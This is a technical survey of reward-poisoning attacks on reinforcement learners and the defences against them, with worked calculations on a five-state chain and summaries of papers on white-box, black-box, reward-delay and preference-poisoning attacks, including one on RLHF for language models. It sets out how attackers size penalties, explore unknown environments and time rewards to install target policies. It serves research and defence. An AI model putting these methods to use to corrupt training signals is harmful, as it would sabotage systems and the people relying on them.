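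Running costs also depend on γ. The bonus and the penalty cost the same when the learner deviates on one step in three at γ = 0.5, one in eleven at γ = 0.9 and one in 101 at γ = 0.99. Against a patient learner, whose γ is close to 1, the penalty therefore has the lower running cost only if deviations are very rare.

### Why short runs can succeed below the limit

These minimums apply once learning has settled. Before that, a smaller penalty can work temporarily. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 for moving right from the left end is too small to work permanently, because it lowers the value of moving right to −0.615, which is still better than the −1 from pushing forever. But the learner's entry for pushing starts at its true Q-value of 0.247 and falls towards −1 gradually. Each push closes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining distance, where α is the step size. Once the entry for moving right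 has fallen to −0.615, the learner pushes 13 times at α = 0.9 before moving right looks better again, and 117 times at α = 0.1.

A learner with a higher discount factor takes longer to learn that it is making no progress. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, a penalty equally far below its limit (7.6 instead of 10.6) keeps the learner pushing for about 140 steps.

Small errors in the Q-table can also keep an attack working when it is slightly too weak on its own, which probably helped Zhang and colleagues' attacks at Δ = 0.1. The best fixed attack of that size shrinks the action gap from 0.1385 to 0.1385 − 0.1 × 1.3439, or about 0.004. An error of a few thousandths in either action's Q-value is then enough to reverse their ranking until the learner next returns to the wall.

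### False rewards far from the decision

An attacker may be able to alter rewards only in states that the learner reaches long after the decision the attacker wants to change. If the action the attacker wants leads to such a state ten steps later and the alternative doesn't, a bonus in that state is multiplied by γ¹⁰ when the learner values the action. A bonus received once must therefore exceed the action gap divided by γ¹⁰. The table gives the smallest bonus needed, as a multiple of the gap, according to how often the learner receives it.

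| How often the learner receives the bonus | Formula | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 / γ¹⁰ | 1,024 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Every ten steps from then on | (1 − γ¹⁰) / γ¹⁰ | 1,023 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Every step from then on | (1 − γ) / γ¹⁰ | 512 | 0.29 | 0.011 |

At γ = 0.5, distance practically rules the attack out, and repetition hardly helps because the later bonuses are even further away. At γ = 0.99, distance weakens the bonus by about 10%, while a state where the learner stays and collects the bonus forever cuts the required amount by a factor of a hundred. Defenders of a learner with a high discount factor should therefore watch the rewards especially closely in states where the learner can stay or keeps returning, even if those states are far from any important decision.

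The multiples assume that the action the attacker wants always leads to the altered state. If it does so only one time in five, a single false reward has to be five times as large. The attacker must also wait about ten more trips after the first false reward for it to affect the decision, because Q-learning passes the change back by only one state per trip.

### Lowering the discount factor as a defence

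In the chain, lowering γ to reduce the amplification of false rewards, or to maximise the perturbation guaranteed to be safe, can make the learner easier to attack. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the guaranteed-safe perturbation from 0.0069 to 0.017, but the perturbation the attacker needs falls from 0.103 to 0.035, and the smallest penalty that works falls by 90%. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 barely changes the required perturbation, which peaks at 0.105 near γ = 0.94.

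A lower γ protects the learner against false rewards that come later than the true ones they compete with, but makes it more vulnerable to false rewards that come earlier. In the example with two rooms, the learner receives the true advantage immediately and most of the false rewards later, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 forces the attacker to use perturbations ten times as large. In the chain, the attacker's bonus for a push arrives at once, while the true advantage lies several steps ahead, so a lower γ helps the attacker.

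A lower γ can also make the learner worse at its real task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors that usually go by the same name. The evaluation discount factor belongs to the task and determines how good a policy really is. The planning discount factor is the one the learner uses to choose its policy, and it can be lower. They prove that, if all rewards lie between 0 and R, a learner that knows the environment exactly loses at most

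R / (1 − γ of the task) − R / (1 − γ of the learner)

With a discount factor of 0.99 for the task and 0.9 for the learner, the worst-case loss is 100R − 10R = 90R, out of a highest possible value of 100R. In the chain the loss is zero, because heading for the goal is the best policy at every γ above 0. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of an environment's rewards and transitions that limit the loss.

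Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found that planning with a lower γ can even improve performance when the learner estimates the environment from limited data. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, set the task's discount factor to 0.99, and gave a certainty-equivalence learner small samples of experience. The learner's true loss followed a U-shaped curve as the planning γ increased, and the γ with the lowest loss was higher when the learner had more data.

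They explain this as overfitting. For a given set of rewards, fewer policies can be optimal under any possible transition probabilities when γ is low. At γ = 0 there is only one, unless immediate rewards tie, while at high γ almost any policy can be optimal. A learner choosing among fewer policies is less likely to pick one that looks best only because of errors in its data.

That explanation doesn't apply to attacks on rewards, because it assumes the rewards are fixed. Jiang and colleagues note that if the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. An attacker who controls the rewards can therefore install any policy, however low the victim sets γ. In addition, sampling errors average out as the learner collects more data, whereas a fixed attack adds the same error to every new record.

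Their method of bounding the loss does extend to an attacker, although they don't consider one. In place of the sampling error, use the most that false rewards can cost the victim, 2Δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the learner's. Adding the cost of the shorter horizon gives a total loss of at most

R / (1 − γ of the task) − (R − 2Δ) / (1 − γ of the learner)

If Δ is less than half of R, this bound shrinks as the learner's γ rises towards the task's, so not lowering γ at all gives the best worst-case guarantee. Jiang and colleagues' sampling term grows faster with γ because its denominator is (1 − γ)² instead of 1 − γ, so an intermediate value can be best in their analysis. Lowering γ may still help in particular environments, such as the one with two rooms, but a victim would have to know that its own environment is similar.

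Neither set of experiments tests this defence. Zhang and colleagues keep the victim's discount factor at γ = 0.9 in their main experiments, and the errors in Jiang and colleagues' data come from sampling, not from an attacker.

### The attacker's own discount factor

An attacker who uses reinforcement learning to find his attack also has a discount factor, which can differ from the victim's. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TD3, the attacker uses 0.99 and the victim 0.9. The attacker's discount factor determines how much he values later progress. If he needs 30 steps to lure the victim to a remote state, success there has a weight of 0.74 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.04 with 0.9, so at 0.9 he would have little reason to begin.

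Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, let the attacker's discount factor change during the attack. The attacker alters the environment but not the rewards. The victim is a Q-learner with a fixed γ of 0.90, looking for the shortest route across a 4 × 4 grid of cells at different heights. The heights affect how likely each move is to succeed, and the attacker changes them up to 15 times while the victim trains. The aim is to make the victim adopt a route three times as long as the shortest one. The attacker can see the victim's actions but not its Q-table.

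The attacker wants the victim to follow the target route (accuracy) and wants to keep changes to the heights small (effort). To combine both in one reward, the attacker would have to decide how much accuracy a unit of effort is worth. Bector and colleagues put only accuracy into the reward and use effort to set the discount factor. Their algorithm, γDDPG, modifies DDPG, the deep-learning method on which TD3 is based.

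In the most successful version, the discount factor ranges from 0.80 to 0.99, depending on the distance between the current environment combined with the victim's current behaviour and the original environment combined with the target behaviour. When the attacker has changed little and the victim mostly follows the target route, the distance is small and the discount factor is low, so the attacker concentrates on nearby improvements. After large changes with poor results, the discount factor rises and the attacker gives more weight to distant alternatives.

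Bector and colleagues first tried fixed discount factors of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the attacker. With the lower ones, the attacker found accurate attacks during training, but these worked less well on victims with different starting values. The best overall was 0.90, which led the victim to take the target action in about 65% of the target states by the end of the test attacks.

During training, the attacker with a fixed discount factor of 0.90 achieved higher accuracy than the adaptive one. In the final test, Bector and colleagues ran 20 attacks with the best strategy from each method, and the adaptive strategy had higher average accuracy and lower average effort in all 20. The p-value is about one in a million, the smallest their statistical test can produce with 20 pairs. But it applies to only one selected strategy per method, so it is weak evidence of how reliably training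 would find an equally good one again. Each method had only four training runs.

The adaptive attacker also beat TEPA, an earlier environment attack that stopped improving after about 11,000 training episodes. This comparison is weaker evidence for adaptive discounting, because TEPA also uses a different reward and a different representation of the victim's behaviour, and Bector and colleagues trained it only once. An attacker who manipulates rewards could adjust his discount factor in the same way, but he would need a different measure of effort. Bector and colleagues' measure compares how the environment responds to actions, so it would not change if he falsified a reward.

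## Since 2021: attackers with limited knowledge, and deep-network learners

An attacker needs to know that heading for the goal is worth 0.385 and pushing against the wall forever is worth −1 to set the penalty in the five-state chain. A real attacker may not know either value. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied what an attacker can achieve when he starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm.

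Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker who targets a sequence of L learners. The learners take turns in the same environment for T steps each, as when many copies of a virtual assistant each learn to serve a user. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, but not the learners' internal workings. They give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product without knowing how the platform ranks products.

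The attacker's cost is the average, over all L × T steps, of

|perturbation| + F if the learner did not take the target action

F is a fixed penalty added to the attacker's cost each time the learner disobeys. Without it, the attacker would minimize his cost by doing nothing. In the chain, suppose the attacker takes 1.39 off the reward for moving right from the left end, and the learner still moves right on 5% of its steps there. His average cost per step at the left end is then 0.05 × (1.39 + F). If he does nothing and the learner moves right 95% of the time, his average cost is 0.95 × F. Attacking has the lower cost once F exceeds about 0.08.

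### Coin flips first, penalties later

Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, called U2, uses the early learners to explore the environment and attacks the rest. During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the learner's action. All actions are then equally good, but the learner can find this out only by trying them.

The proof compares this environment with two others, in which one action in one state gives a slightly higher or slightly lower average reward than a coin flip. A learner that rarely tries that action sees almost the same data in all three environments, so it makes much the same choice in each, and that choice is wrong in one of the altered environments. An algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy in any environment therefore has to try every action in every state reasonably often. A more accurate algorithm has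 to try them more often, so each learner collects more data for the attacker.

From this data, the attacker estimates the average reward and the next-state probabilities for each state and action. His margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of observations. He then calculates the penalties from the white-box attack, which leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, using the highest plausible value of each unwanted action and the lowest plausible value of following the target policy. In the chain, if each value could be off by 0.1, he would deduct 0.485 + 1.1 = 1.585 instead of 1.385. The larger deduction works in every environment consistent with his data.

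The attacker stops exploring when he can be sure that no penalty exceeds the white-box penalty by more than m, an amount he chooses in advance.

### What ignorance adds to the cost

With high probability, the attacker's average cost per step is at most

(k / L) × (R + 1 + F + an allowance for noise) + (P + F + m) × the share of steps on which a learner deviates

Here k is the number of learners the attacker uses for exploration, R is the size of the largest true reward, and P is the largest white-box penalty. An attacker who knew the environment would have a bound of (P + F) times the share of deviations. Not knowing the environment therefore adds the cost of the k exploratory learners and up to m for each later deviation.

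Both additions can become negligible. The bound on k grows only with the logarithm of L, so exploratory learners make up a smaller fraction of a longer sequence. The share of deviations falls as training gets longer, as in the white-box attack. An attacker who can watch other learners before starting doesn't need to corrupt any of them for exploration.

However, he may need an enormous number of observations. One example is an environment with five states, two actions, rewards that span a range of 1, and noise of about the same size. An attacker who faces 1,000 learners there, wants 95% confidence in his estimates and sets m to 0.1 needs about 1.7 billion observations of every state-action pair at γ = 0.9 before he can stop exploring. At γ = 0.99 he needs about 11,000 times as many, because the margin of error on a value contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², and the number of observations grows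 with the square of that factor. A high discount factor thus gives a learner protection against an ignorant attacker that it doesn't give against a knowledgeable one.

These numbers come from a deliberately cautious stopping rule, and an attacker willing to accept some risk could begin much earlier. Still, the theorem mainly describes the limit of a very long sequence of learners, so it is of little use to an attacker with a single victim, who has no other learners to explore with.

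This guarantee covers UCB-H, a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, but like the white-box guarantee, it doesn't cover Q-learning with a constant rate of random actions.

### When a network replaces the table

A deep Q-network, or DQN, stores its Q-values in the weights of a neural network. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, it adjusts the weights to reduce

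( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error from ordinary Q-learning. As with the three features on the 20-state walk, one correction can change the estimates for many states, including states where the attacker has changed nothing.

DQN also keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so a single false reward can be used in many updates, even long after the attacker has stopped.

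The ceiling of Δ / (1 − γ) still applies to the correct Q-values for the falsified rewards, but a deep network is no longer guaranteed to find those values. Zhang and colleagues' thresholds therefore no longer guarantee the outcome of an attack. A perturbation below the safe limit leaves the best policy unchanged, but it might still drive the network to a different policy. A perturbation above the sufficient limit makes the target policy optimal, but doesn't ensure that the network learns it.

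Calculating the best attack also becomes impractical. The methods for tabular learners need a number for every state and action, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many of both.

Many deep learners are not primarily temporal-difference learners. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that led to more reward than expected. PPO and A2C also train a network to estimate values, but use it only to judge how good the results were. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are hybrids that learn Q-values by temporal-difference updates and train a second network to choose actions with high Q-values. Wu and colleagues note that value-based methods generally do well with a limited set of separate actions, while policy-based methods handle continuous actions more naturally.

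### Choosing which updates to attack

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, focused on policy-gradient learners. Their attacker does not know the environment, but intercepts each batch of experience before the learner trains on it and can change the states, actions or rewards.

The attacker's budget limits how many batches he can attack and the root-mean-square change per step within each one. If the second limit is 0.6 and a batch has 1,000 steps, he can change every reward by 0.6 or a single reward by about 19. Neither limit is directly comparable with a cap on the change to each individual reward.

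The attack, VA2C-P, decides separately how to change a batch and whether the change is worth making.

- The attacker trains his own network on the true rewards to estimate how well the learner's policy really does. The learner's own estimates become unreliable under attack, but his don't.
- Using those estimates, he searches for the change to the batch that would make the next policy as bad as possible.
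- He simulates the learner's update with and without the change and measures how much the two resulting policies differ.
- He goes ahead only if the difference is large compared with those for earlier batches. With enough budget for 30% of the remaining batches, he attacks when the difference is in the top 30%.

The attacker simulates only one update ahead, because it can't know what data the learner will collect later. A white-box attacker copies the learner's policy for the simulation. A black-box attacker trains an imitation of it on the same data, but still has to know which algorithm the learner uses.

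Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy-gradient algorithms (a basic version, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) in five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a robot run, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs each. The attack reduced the learners' rewards more than random changes did, and random changes sometimes helped the learners. In almost all cases it also did better than a version that designed its changes in the same way but picked the batches at random, so the choice of batches mattered too. The black-box version was weaker than the white-box one but still effective.

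The attack could also teach learners a policy chosen by the attacker. In two of the tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it taught them to keep choosing the action "right".

These results provide little evidence about temporal-difference learners, except for an extra experiment on SAC, one of the hybrids, in which false rewards substantially reduced performance. The attacker in that experiment could alter every batch and had to see which past experiences the learner had sampled for each update. Someone who alters rewards as they arrive would have much less access.

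### Penalising arbitrary actions

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an attacker with even less knowledge. The attacker knows which states and actions are possible, but not how the environment works or what algorithm the victim uses. He also has little computing power, and he tries only to make the learner perform badly.

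The attacker picks an arbitrary action for each state before training begins. In the action-evasion attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner takes that action or one close to it. In the action-inducing attack, the attacker subtracts that amount whenever the learner does anything else. Both attacks are fixed and leave the rewards for the intended behaviour unchanged, so the attacker alters fewer rewards as the learner adopts that behaviour.

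The attacks work because even an arbitrary restriction often does severe damage. In a maze, banning one direction at every junction is likely to block the only way out. In an open field the learner can walk around such a ban, so forcing it to follow arbitrary directions does more damage. The chain has only two actions, so banning one forces the other and the two attacks are equivalent. If the attacker chooses at random which action to penalise in each of the four states, there is a 1 in 16 chance that moving right is never penalised. Otherwise, if the penalties are large enough, a learner that starts at the left end never reaches the goal.

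Rakhsha and colleagues could rely on proven properties of their learners, but Xu and colleagues have to assume that a deep learner finds a nearly optimal policy in any fixed environment and takes actions close to that policy's on all but a small share of steps. Under this assumption, the attacker alters rewards on at most about that share of steps. The assumption held in a test on MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Learners there rarely took penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. The assumption may have failed in the spacecraft-landing task, where the attacks did little harm to one version of DQN.

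The victims included two versions of DQN, the three hybrids and PPO. The table shows the results for the hybrids TD3 and SAC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each number is the score of the best policy the learner found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496.

| Victim and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
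| TD3, changes at random moments | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, changes at random moments | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Action evasion ruined both learners by altering just 2% of the rewards. The effect appears quite suddenly as the share of altered rewards rises from 0.5% to 2%. The action-inducing attack did worse with the larger budget, which is hard to explain except by chance, and some results varied widely between runs.

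The attacker could alter the reward on only 2% of steps, but each change was large. The attacker altered rewards by 25 at a time, while Xu and colleagues put the range of average reward per step on Hopper at 4. Across their eight tasks, the largest perturbation was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the task's range. On Hopper, changing 2% of 600,000 steps by 25 each gives a total perturbation of up to 300,000, which is about 14% of the roughly 2.1 million in reward that a well-trained robot would collect in the same time.

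They also limited the total perturbation in each episode, and say they kept it below the difference between the best and worst possible scores. But some of the limits they list are higher than that. The limit is 200 for MountainCar, where the difference is 100, and 500 for another task, Acrobot, where the difference is 400.

A cruder attack, reversing the sign of rewards, shows why it matters which rewards the attacker changes. Reversing every reward would make the worst policy look best, but an attacker with a limited budget can't do that. With a budget of 1% of steps, the attack lowered TD3's score on Hopper only to 3,157 and didn't lower SAC's at all.

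Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion with VA2C-P, using Sun and colleagues' code and measure of cost. The victim was PPO, learning to control a simulated swimmer. Its average reward during training was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under VA2C-P and 14.75 under action evasion. Action evasion ran 52 times as fast as VA2C-P. The average fell to −2.16 when the penalties targeted the actions of an expert policy, which a black-box attacker would not have. The comparison covers only one task and a policy-gradient victim, and the PPO program in Sun and colleagues' code learned poorly even without an attack.

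### Black-box attacks since 2023

The experiments of 2020 and 2022 are historical results about small agents. Sun and colleagues' policy networks, for example, had two layers of 64 units. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) reports leading deep learners to various target policies, whereas the earlier attack aimed only at poor performance. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies learners that train on stored data and reports that its attack is much more efficient than random ones.

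*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) studies an attacker who can change both the rewards and where actions lead, but doesn't know how the environment works. He uses samples to estimate which small adjustments to his attack would bring the learner closer to the target policy. The learner adopted that policy in a maze, but this was the only maze tested. The result also doesn't show what false rewards would achieve alone, because the attacker could change where actions lead as well.

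By 2026 researchers were also studying attacks on language models' training data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses how few recorded human preferences an attacker must reverse to produce a policy of the attacker's choice.

### True rewards at the wrong time

The attacker in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) can change only the time a reward arrives, whereas all the attackers above change its size. In a robot, one program may compute the reward from camera images while another trains the learner. An attacker who takes over the scheduler, which decides when each program runs, can delay a reward by a limited number of steps, so the learner credits it to the wrong action.

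In the chain, suppose that every episode starts at the left end and every reward arrives one step late. The 0.9 for reaching the goal then arrives on the first move of the next episode, and the other three moves bring −0.1 each. For a learner that heads straight for the goal, moving right from the left end comes to be worth

0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081) = 0.656

If the learner now pushes against the wall as its first move, it also receives 0.9 and stays at the left end, which has an estimated value of 0.656. The target for pushing is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.656 = 1.49, more than twice the value of moving right. So a constant one-step delay is enough to make pushing look attractive. The effect doesn't last, because further pushes in the same episode bring only −0.1. To keep the learner at the wall, an attacker would have to choose which rewards to release, and when.

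Sarkar and colleagues define two threat models. In the reward-delay model, the attacker stores recent rewards and can release them in any order or discard them. In the reward-shifting model, each reward carries a secure time stamp as a basic security measure. The attacker must then release rewards in their original order, but can still postpone or drop some of them.

Their attacker can read the learner's memory but not write to it. Like Zhang and colleagues' attacker, he treats the victim as part of his own environment, and he uses deep Q-learning to decide what to release. Since he can't see the final policy until training ends, he needs a substitute reward at each step. To install a target policy, he counts a success whenever the learner's predicted update moves its choices closer to the target. To ruin performance, he gives higher scores to updates that lead the learner to prefer actions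 with low value under its old Q-values.

The attacker can also use a simple rule that needs no training. In a state he cares about, he releases the highest stored reward if the learner currently prefers a target action and the lowest if it doesn't. In other states, he releases a stored reward at random.

"Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests its attacks against DQN, a temporal-difference learner, on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Even naive delays easily ruined the agents' performance. Making the agents learn a target policy was harder, but the attacks were still highly effective. They were nearly as effective under the reward-shifting model, in which delayed rewards must stay in order, so preserving the order provided little protection.

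A time stamp that only enforces the order of rewards does not tie each reward to the action that earned it. In the chain, the one-step delay keeps every reward in order but still misleads the learner. Sarkar and colleagues therefore recommend hardware and software that are guaranteed to keep rewards, states and actions synchronised.

### A fixed number of rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, restricted the attacker differently, giving it a fixed number of rewards and letting it choose when to deliver them. They generated such adversaries using recurrent neural networks that model how a person or a program makes choices. The adversaries steered both Q-learners and people towards target choices. The method also succeeded with people in two other tasks, one that required them to hold back a response and one about social decisions.

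In the task where participants chose between options, the program fetched the rewards before each choice, so the adversary had to set them before seeing the choice. It can still strongly influence what the learner chooses. Suppose options A and B must each carry a reward of 1 on exactly 25 of 100 trials, and the adversary wants the learner to choose A. The learner starts with both estimates at zero and always picks the option with the higher one. Once the learner has received one reward from A, its estimate for A stays positive, because later unrewarded choices shrink the estimate but never bring it to zero. The adversary can then place all 25 of B's rewards on trials when the learner is certain to choose A, so the learner never finds out that B gives rewards.

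Experimenting helps the learner only a little. A learner that chooses at random on one trial in ten picks B on one trial in twenty while it prefers A. If the adversary places all 25 of B's rewards on trials when the learner prefers A, the learner receives 1.25 of them on average. If one of these rewards makes the learner prefer B, the adversary can stop rewarding B until the learner goes back to A.

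Each option gives rewards of the same size, and equally often, as under a fair schedule. A victim who checks for implausibly large rewards, or compares the totals for A and B, finds nothing wrong. Someone who knew the original schedule could add up the differences, but if the rewards were going to be random anyway, there may be no original to compare with.

The ceiling on learned values doesn't help either, because moving a reward of 1 to another trial counts as a perturbation of 1 on both trials. That is the whole range of the rewards, so the ceiling excludes nothing. The adversary exploits the match between the rewards and what the learner is about to do, which can't be measured by the size of a perturbation. The adversary's success with people suggests that the weakness is not specific to Q-learning.

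## Since 2021: learners designed to withstand false rewards

An attacker who can change every reward by any amount can make any policy look best. A learner that sees only the false rewards therefore can't work out the true ones unless it assumes something about the attacker. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021; journal version 2023) assumes that the attacker makes a chosen target policy look best with the smallest possible change to the reward table, measured by Euclidean distance.

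### Reasoning backwards from a least-change attack

The smallest example in the journal version has one state and seven actions. The best action earns 10, another earns 9, the attacker's target action earns 3, and the other four earn less than 7. The attacker wants the target action to earn at least 1 more than any other. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the 10 and the 9 to 7 and raises the 3 to 8.

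The learner sees rewards of 8, 7 and 7. An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible lowers an action's reward only as far as necessary, so any action he lowered must now be exactly 1 below the best. He also raises the target action's reward by the total he takes from the others (here 3 + 2 = 5). The true rewards must therefore be 8 − a − b for the target action and 7 + a and 7 + b for the other two, where a and b are unknown but not negative.

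The learner considers every true reward table that a least-change attack would turn into the table it sees, and picks the policy whose lowest true score across those tables is highest. Always taking the apparently best action could earn 8 or any amount below it. Always taking one of the tied actions earns at least 7. Taking each of the three actions a third of the time earns 22/3, or about 7.33, whatever a and b are, and no other policy guarantees more. The defended learner therefore earns about 7.33, compared with 3 for an undefended one, but one of the actions would have earned 10.

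With several states the argument is geometric. A policy's score is 1 − γ times its expected discounted sum of rewards, and the attacker wants the target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by a margin m. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality, so the reward tables that satisfy it have a flat boundary. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The false table thus reveals the direction in which the attacker moved the rewards, but not how far. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true tables are exactly

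false rewards + Σ α(s, a) × (visits of the altered policy − visits of the target policy)

The altered policy follows the target policy except that it takes action a in state s. The sum runs over the alterations that lose exactly m, and each α is an unknown nonnegative number. A policy's visits are the discounted shares of time it spends taking each action in each state.

The learner maximises its score under the false rewards, subject to one constraint for each of these alterations. Its visits must overlap with the altered policy's at least as much as with the target policy's, where overlap is the sum, over all states and actions, of the two policies' visits multiplied together. The unknown α's then cannot bring its true score below its score under the false rewards, which the learner can calculate.

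This is a linear program, which an ordinary laptop solved in 1.83 seconds for an environment with 100 states. However, the learner needs the whole false reward table and the environment's transition probabilities, and a temporal-difference learner would first have to estimate both.

Against the least-change attack on the five-state chain at γ = 0.9, the constraint limits how often the learner may push against the wall. Heading for the goal gives the four moves to the right discounted counts of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, while pushing forever amounts to 10 discounted pushes. If the learner moves right from the left end with probability q, it needs

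q × (1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + 0.531) ≥ (1 − q) × 10

so q must be at least 0.77. With q at that minimum, the learner reaches the goal slightly late, and the left end has a true value of 0.345. The best policy gives 0.385 and the attacker's policy −1. (The theorem assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which isn't so in the chain, but this calculation needs only the comparison at the left end.)

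### Guessing the attacker's margin

The learner normally isn't given the margin m, so it sets an upper limit M on it. It finds the smallest amount by which the apparently best policy beats any policy that differs from it in one state. If this gap is at most M, the learner treats it as an attacker's margin and applies its defense; otherwise, it treats the rewards as true.

After an attack in which m is at most M, the smallest gap equals m, so the learner does as well as if it had known the margin. When m is larger than M, the learner adopts the target policy and the defence has no effect.

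The defence can also reduce the learner's reward when there is no attack. If the learner in the seven-action example saw the true rewards of 10 and 9 and had set M to 2, it would choose between those two actions at random and lose 0.5 on average. In a one-state environment, this loss never exceeds M.

An attacker who knows M can use a larger margin. In the seven-action example, raising the margin from 1 to just over 2 defeats a learner with M = 2, and the Euclidean size of the attack grows only from 6.16 to 6.98, provided the other four rewards are low enough not to matter. The learner could respond by raising M, but that would increase its possible loss when nobody attacks. Banihashem and colleagues leave the analysis of this game between attacker and learner to future work.

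### When the attacker isn't thrifty

The guarantee depends on what the learner knows about the attacker's cost:

| What the attacker minimises | Is there a guarantee? | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, or the sum of all changes | Yes | Efficient |
| One of a family of distances that includes these two, but the learner doesn't know which | Yes | NP-hard |
| The largest perturbation | Not in every environment | NP-hard |
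| Possibly nothing | No | – |

An attacker who minimises only his largest change to any reward can change every other reward by up to the same amount without affecting that maximum, so the learner can infer less about the true rewards from the false ones. If the attacker may not be minimising anything, the true rewards could have any values.

In the second case, the learner can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for any policy that never takes a target action, but this guarantee can be useless in practice. In the chain, a learner following such a policy would move right from the left end and left from every other state, so it would never reach the goal.

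An attacker who changes the rewards more than he needs to can also mislead the learner about which actions he lowered. In the seven-action example, he could lower the rewards of 10 and 9 to 5 and raise the reward of a worthless action to 7. The learner would then choose between the target action and the worthless one, and calculate a guaranteed reward of 7.5 that it doesn't get.

Even against a thrifty attacker, a guaranteed minimum doesn't show that the learner does better with the defence than without it. The 2021 version compares the two directly. Let L be the true score the learner loses without a defence, compared with the best policy, and D the score under false rewards that the defence gives up. If actions have no influence on which state comes next, the defended learner loses at most the larger of D and

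½ (L + m) + D − m

In the seven-action example, L is 7, m is 1 and D is 0.67, so the limit is 3.67, and the actual loss is 2.67. When actions influence the next state, the loss can exceed this limit. To check for this, the learner takes both the defended policy and the target policy, and calculates each one's overlap with an altered policy minus its overlap with the target policy. If the result is smaller for the defended policy, some possible true rewards make the defence arbitrarily worse than no defence.

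The experiments used small environments. In Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain with γ = 0.99, the defended learner scored 0.03 under the true rewards, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and −0.42 for the target policy. In a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever M was at least m. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because it broke the exact ties that identify altered actions. Accepting approximate ties helped, but when there was no noise, it could make the learner treat unaltered actions as altered.

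### Robust averages for temporal-difference learning

An attacker who can replace rewards with numbers of any size can move the values learned by TD(0) anywhere, even if each reward has only a tiny probability ε of being replaced. Maity and Mitra defend against this with Robust-TD, which updates using an estimate based on all rewards so far instead of the raw reward. A few huge rewards can't distort this estimate.

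In the chain, replacing one in a thousand of the rewards for moving from state 3 to state 4 with −400 lowers their average from −0.1 to about −0.5 but leaves the median at −0.1. When true rewards vary, however, the median can be a bad estimate of the average. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 1 but its median reward is 0.

Robust-TD therefore uses a median of means. It divides the data into buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the median of these averages. There are at least 12 buckets for every false reward it expects, so few of them contain one. For a learner with linear features, the whole procedure is as follows:

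1. Wait for an initial period without changing any estimates.
2. For each feature, multiply every past reward by the value of that feature in the state where the reward arrived.
3. Keep only every τ-th product, so that the remaining ones are nearly independent, and compute their median of means.
4. If the resulting set of estimates is implausibly large, replace it with zeros. The limit tightens as data accumulate.
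5. Make the usual TD(0) update, with these estimates in place of the term that contains the latest reward.

As the data grow, the expected squared error falls towards a remainder of order ε / (1 − γ)², so the error is of order √ε / (1 − γ). The size of the false rewards no longer matters. But false rewards must be a hundred times rarer at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9 to leave the same error.

The square root comes from the bucket size. With 12 buckets per false reward, each bucket holds about 1 / (12ε) rewards, and its average typically differs from the true average by about √(12ε) standard deviations of the true rewards. The few corrupted buckets can shift the median of the bucket averages by roughly that much.

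### Why some error remains

Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. For any estimator, there is an environment and an attack for which, with probability at least one half, the error is at least a constant times

ρ √ε / (1 − γ)

where ρ is the largest standard deviation the true rewards may have. They construct two environments with different values in which the learner sees the same data.

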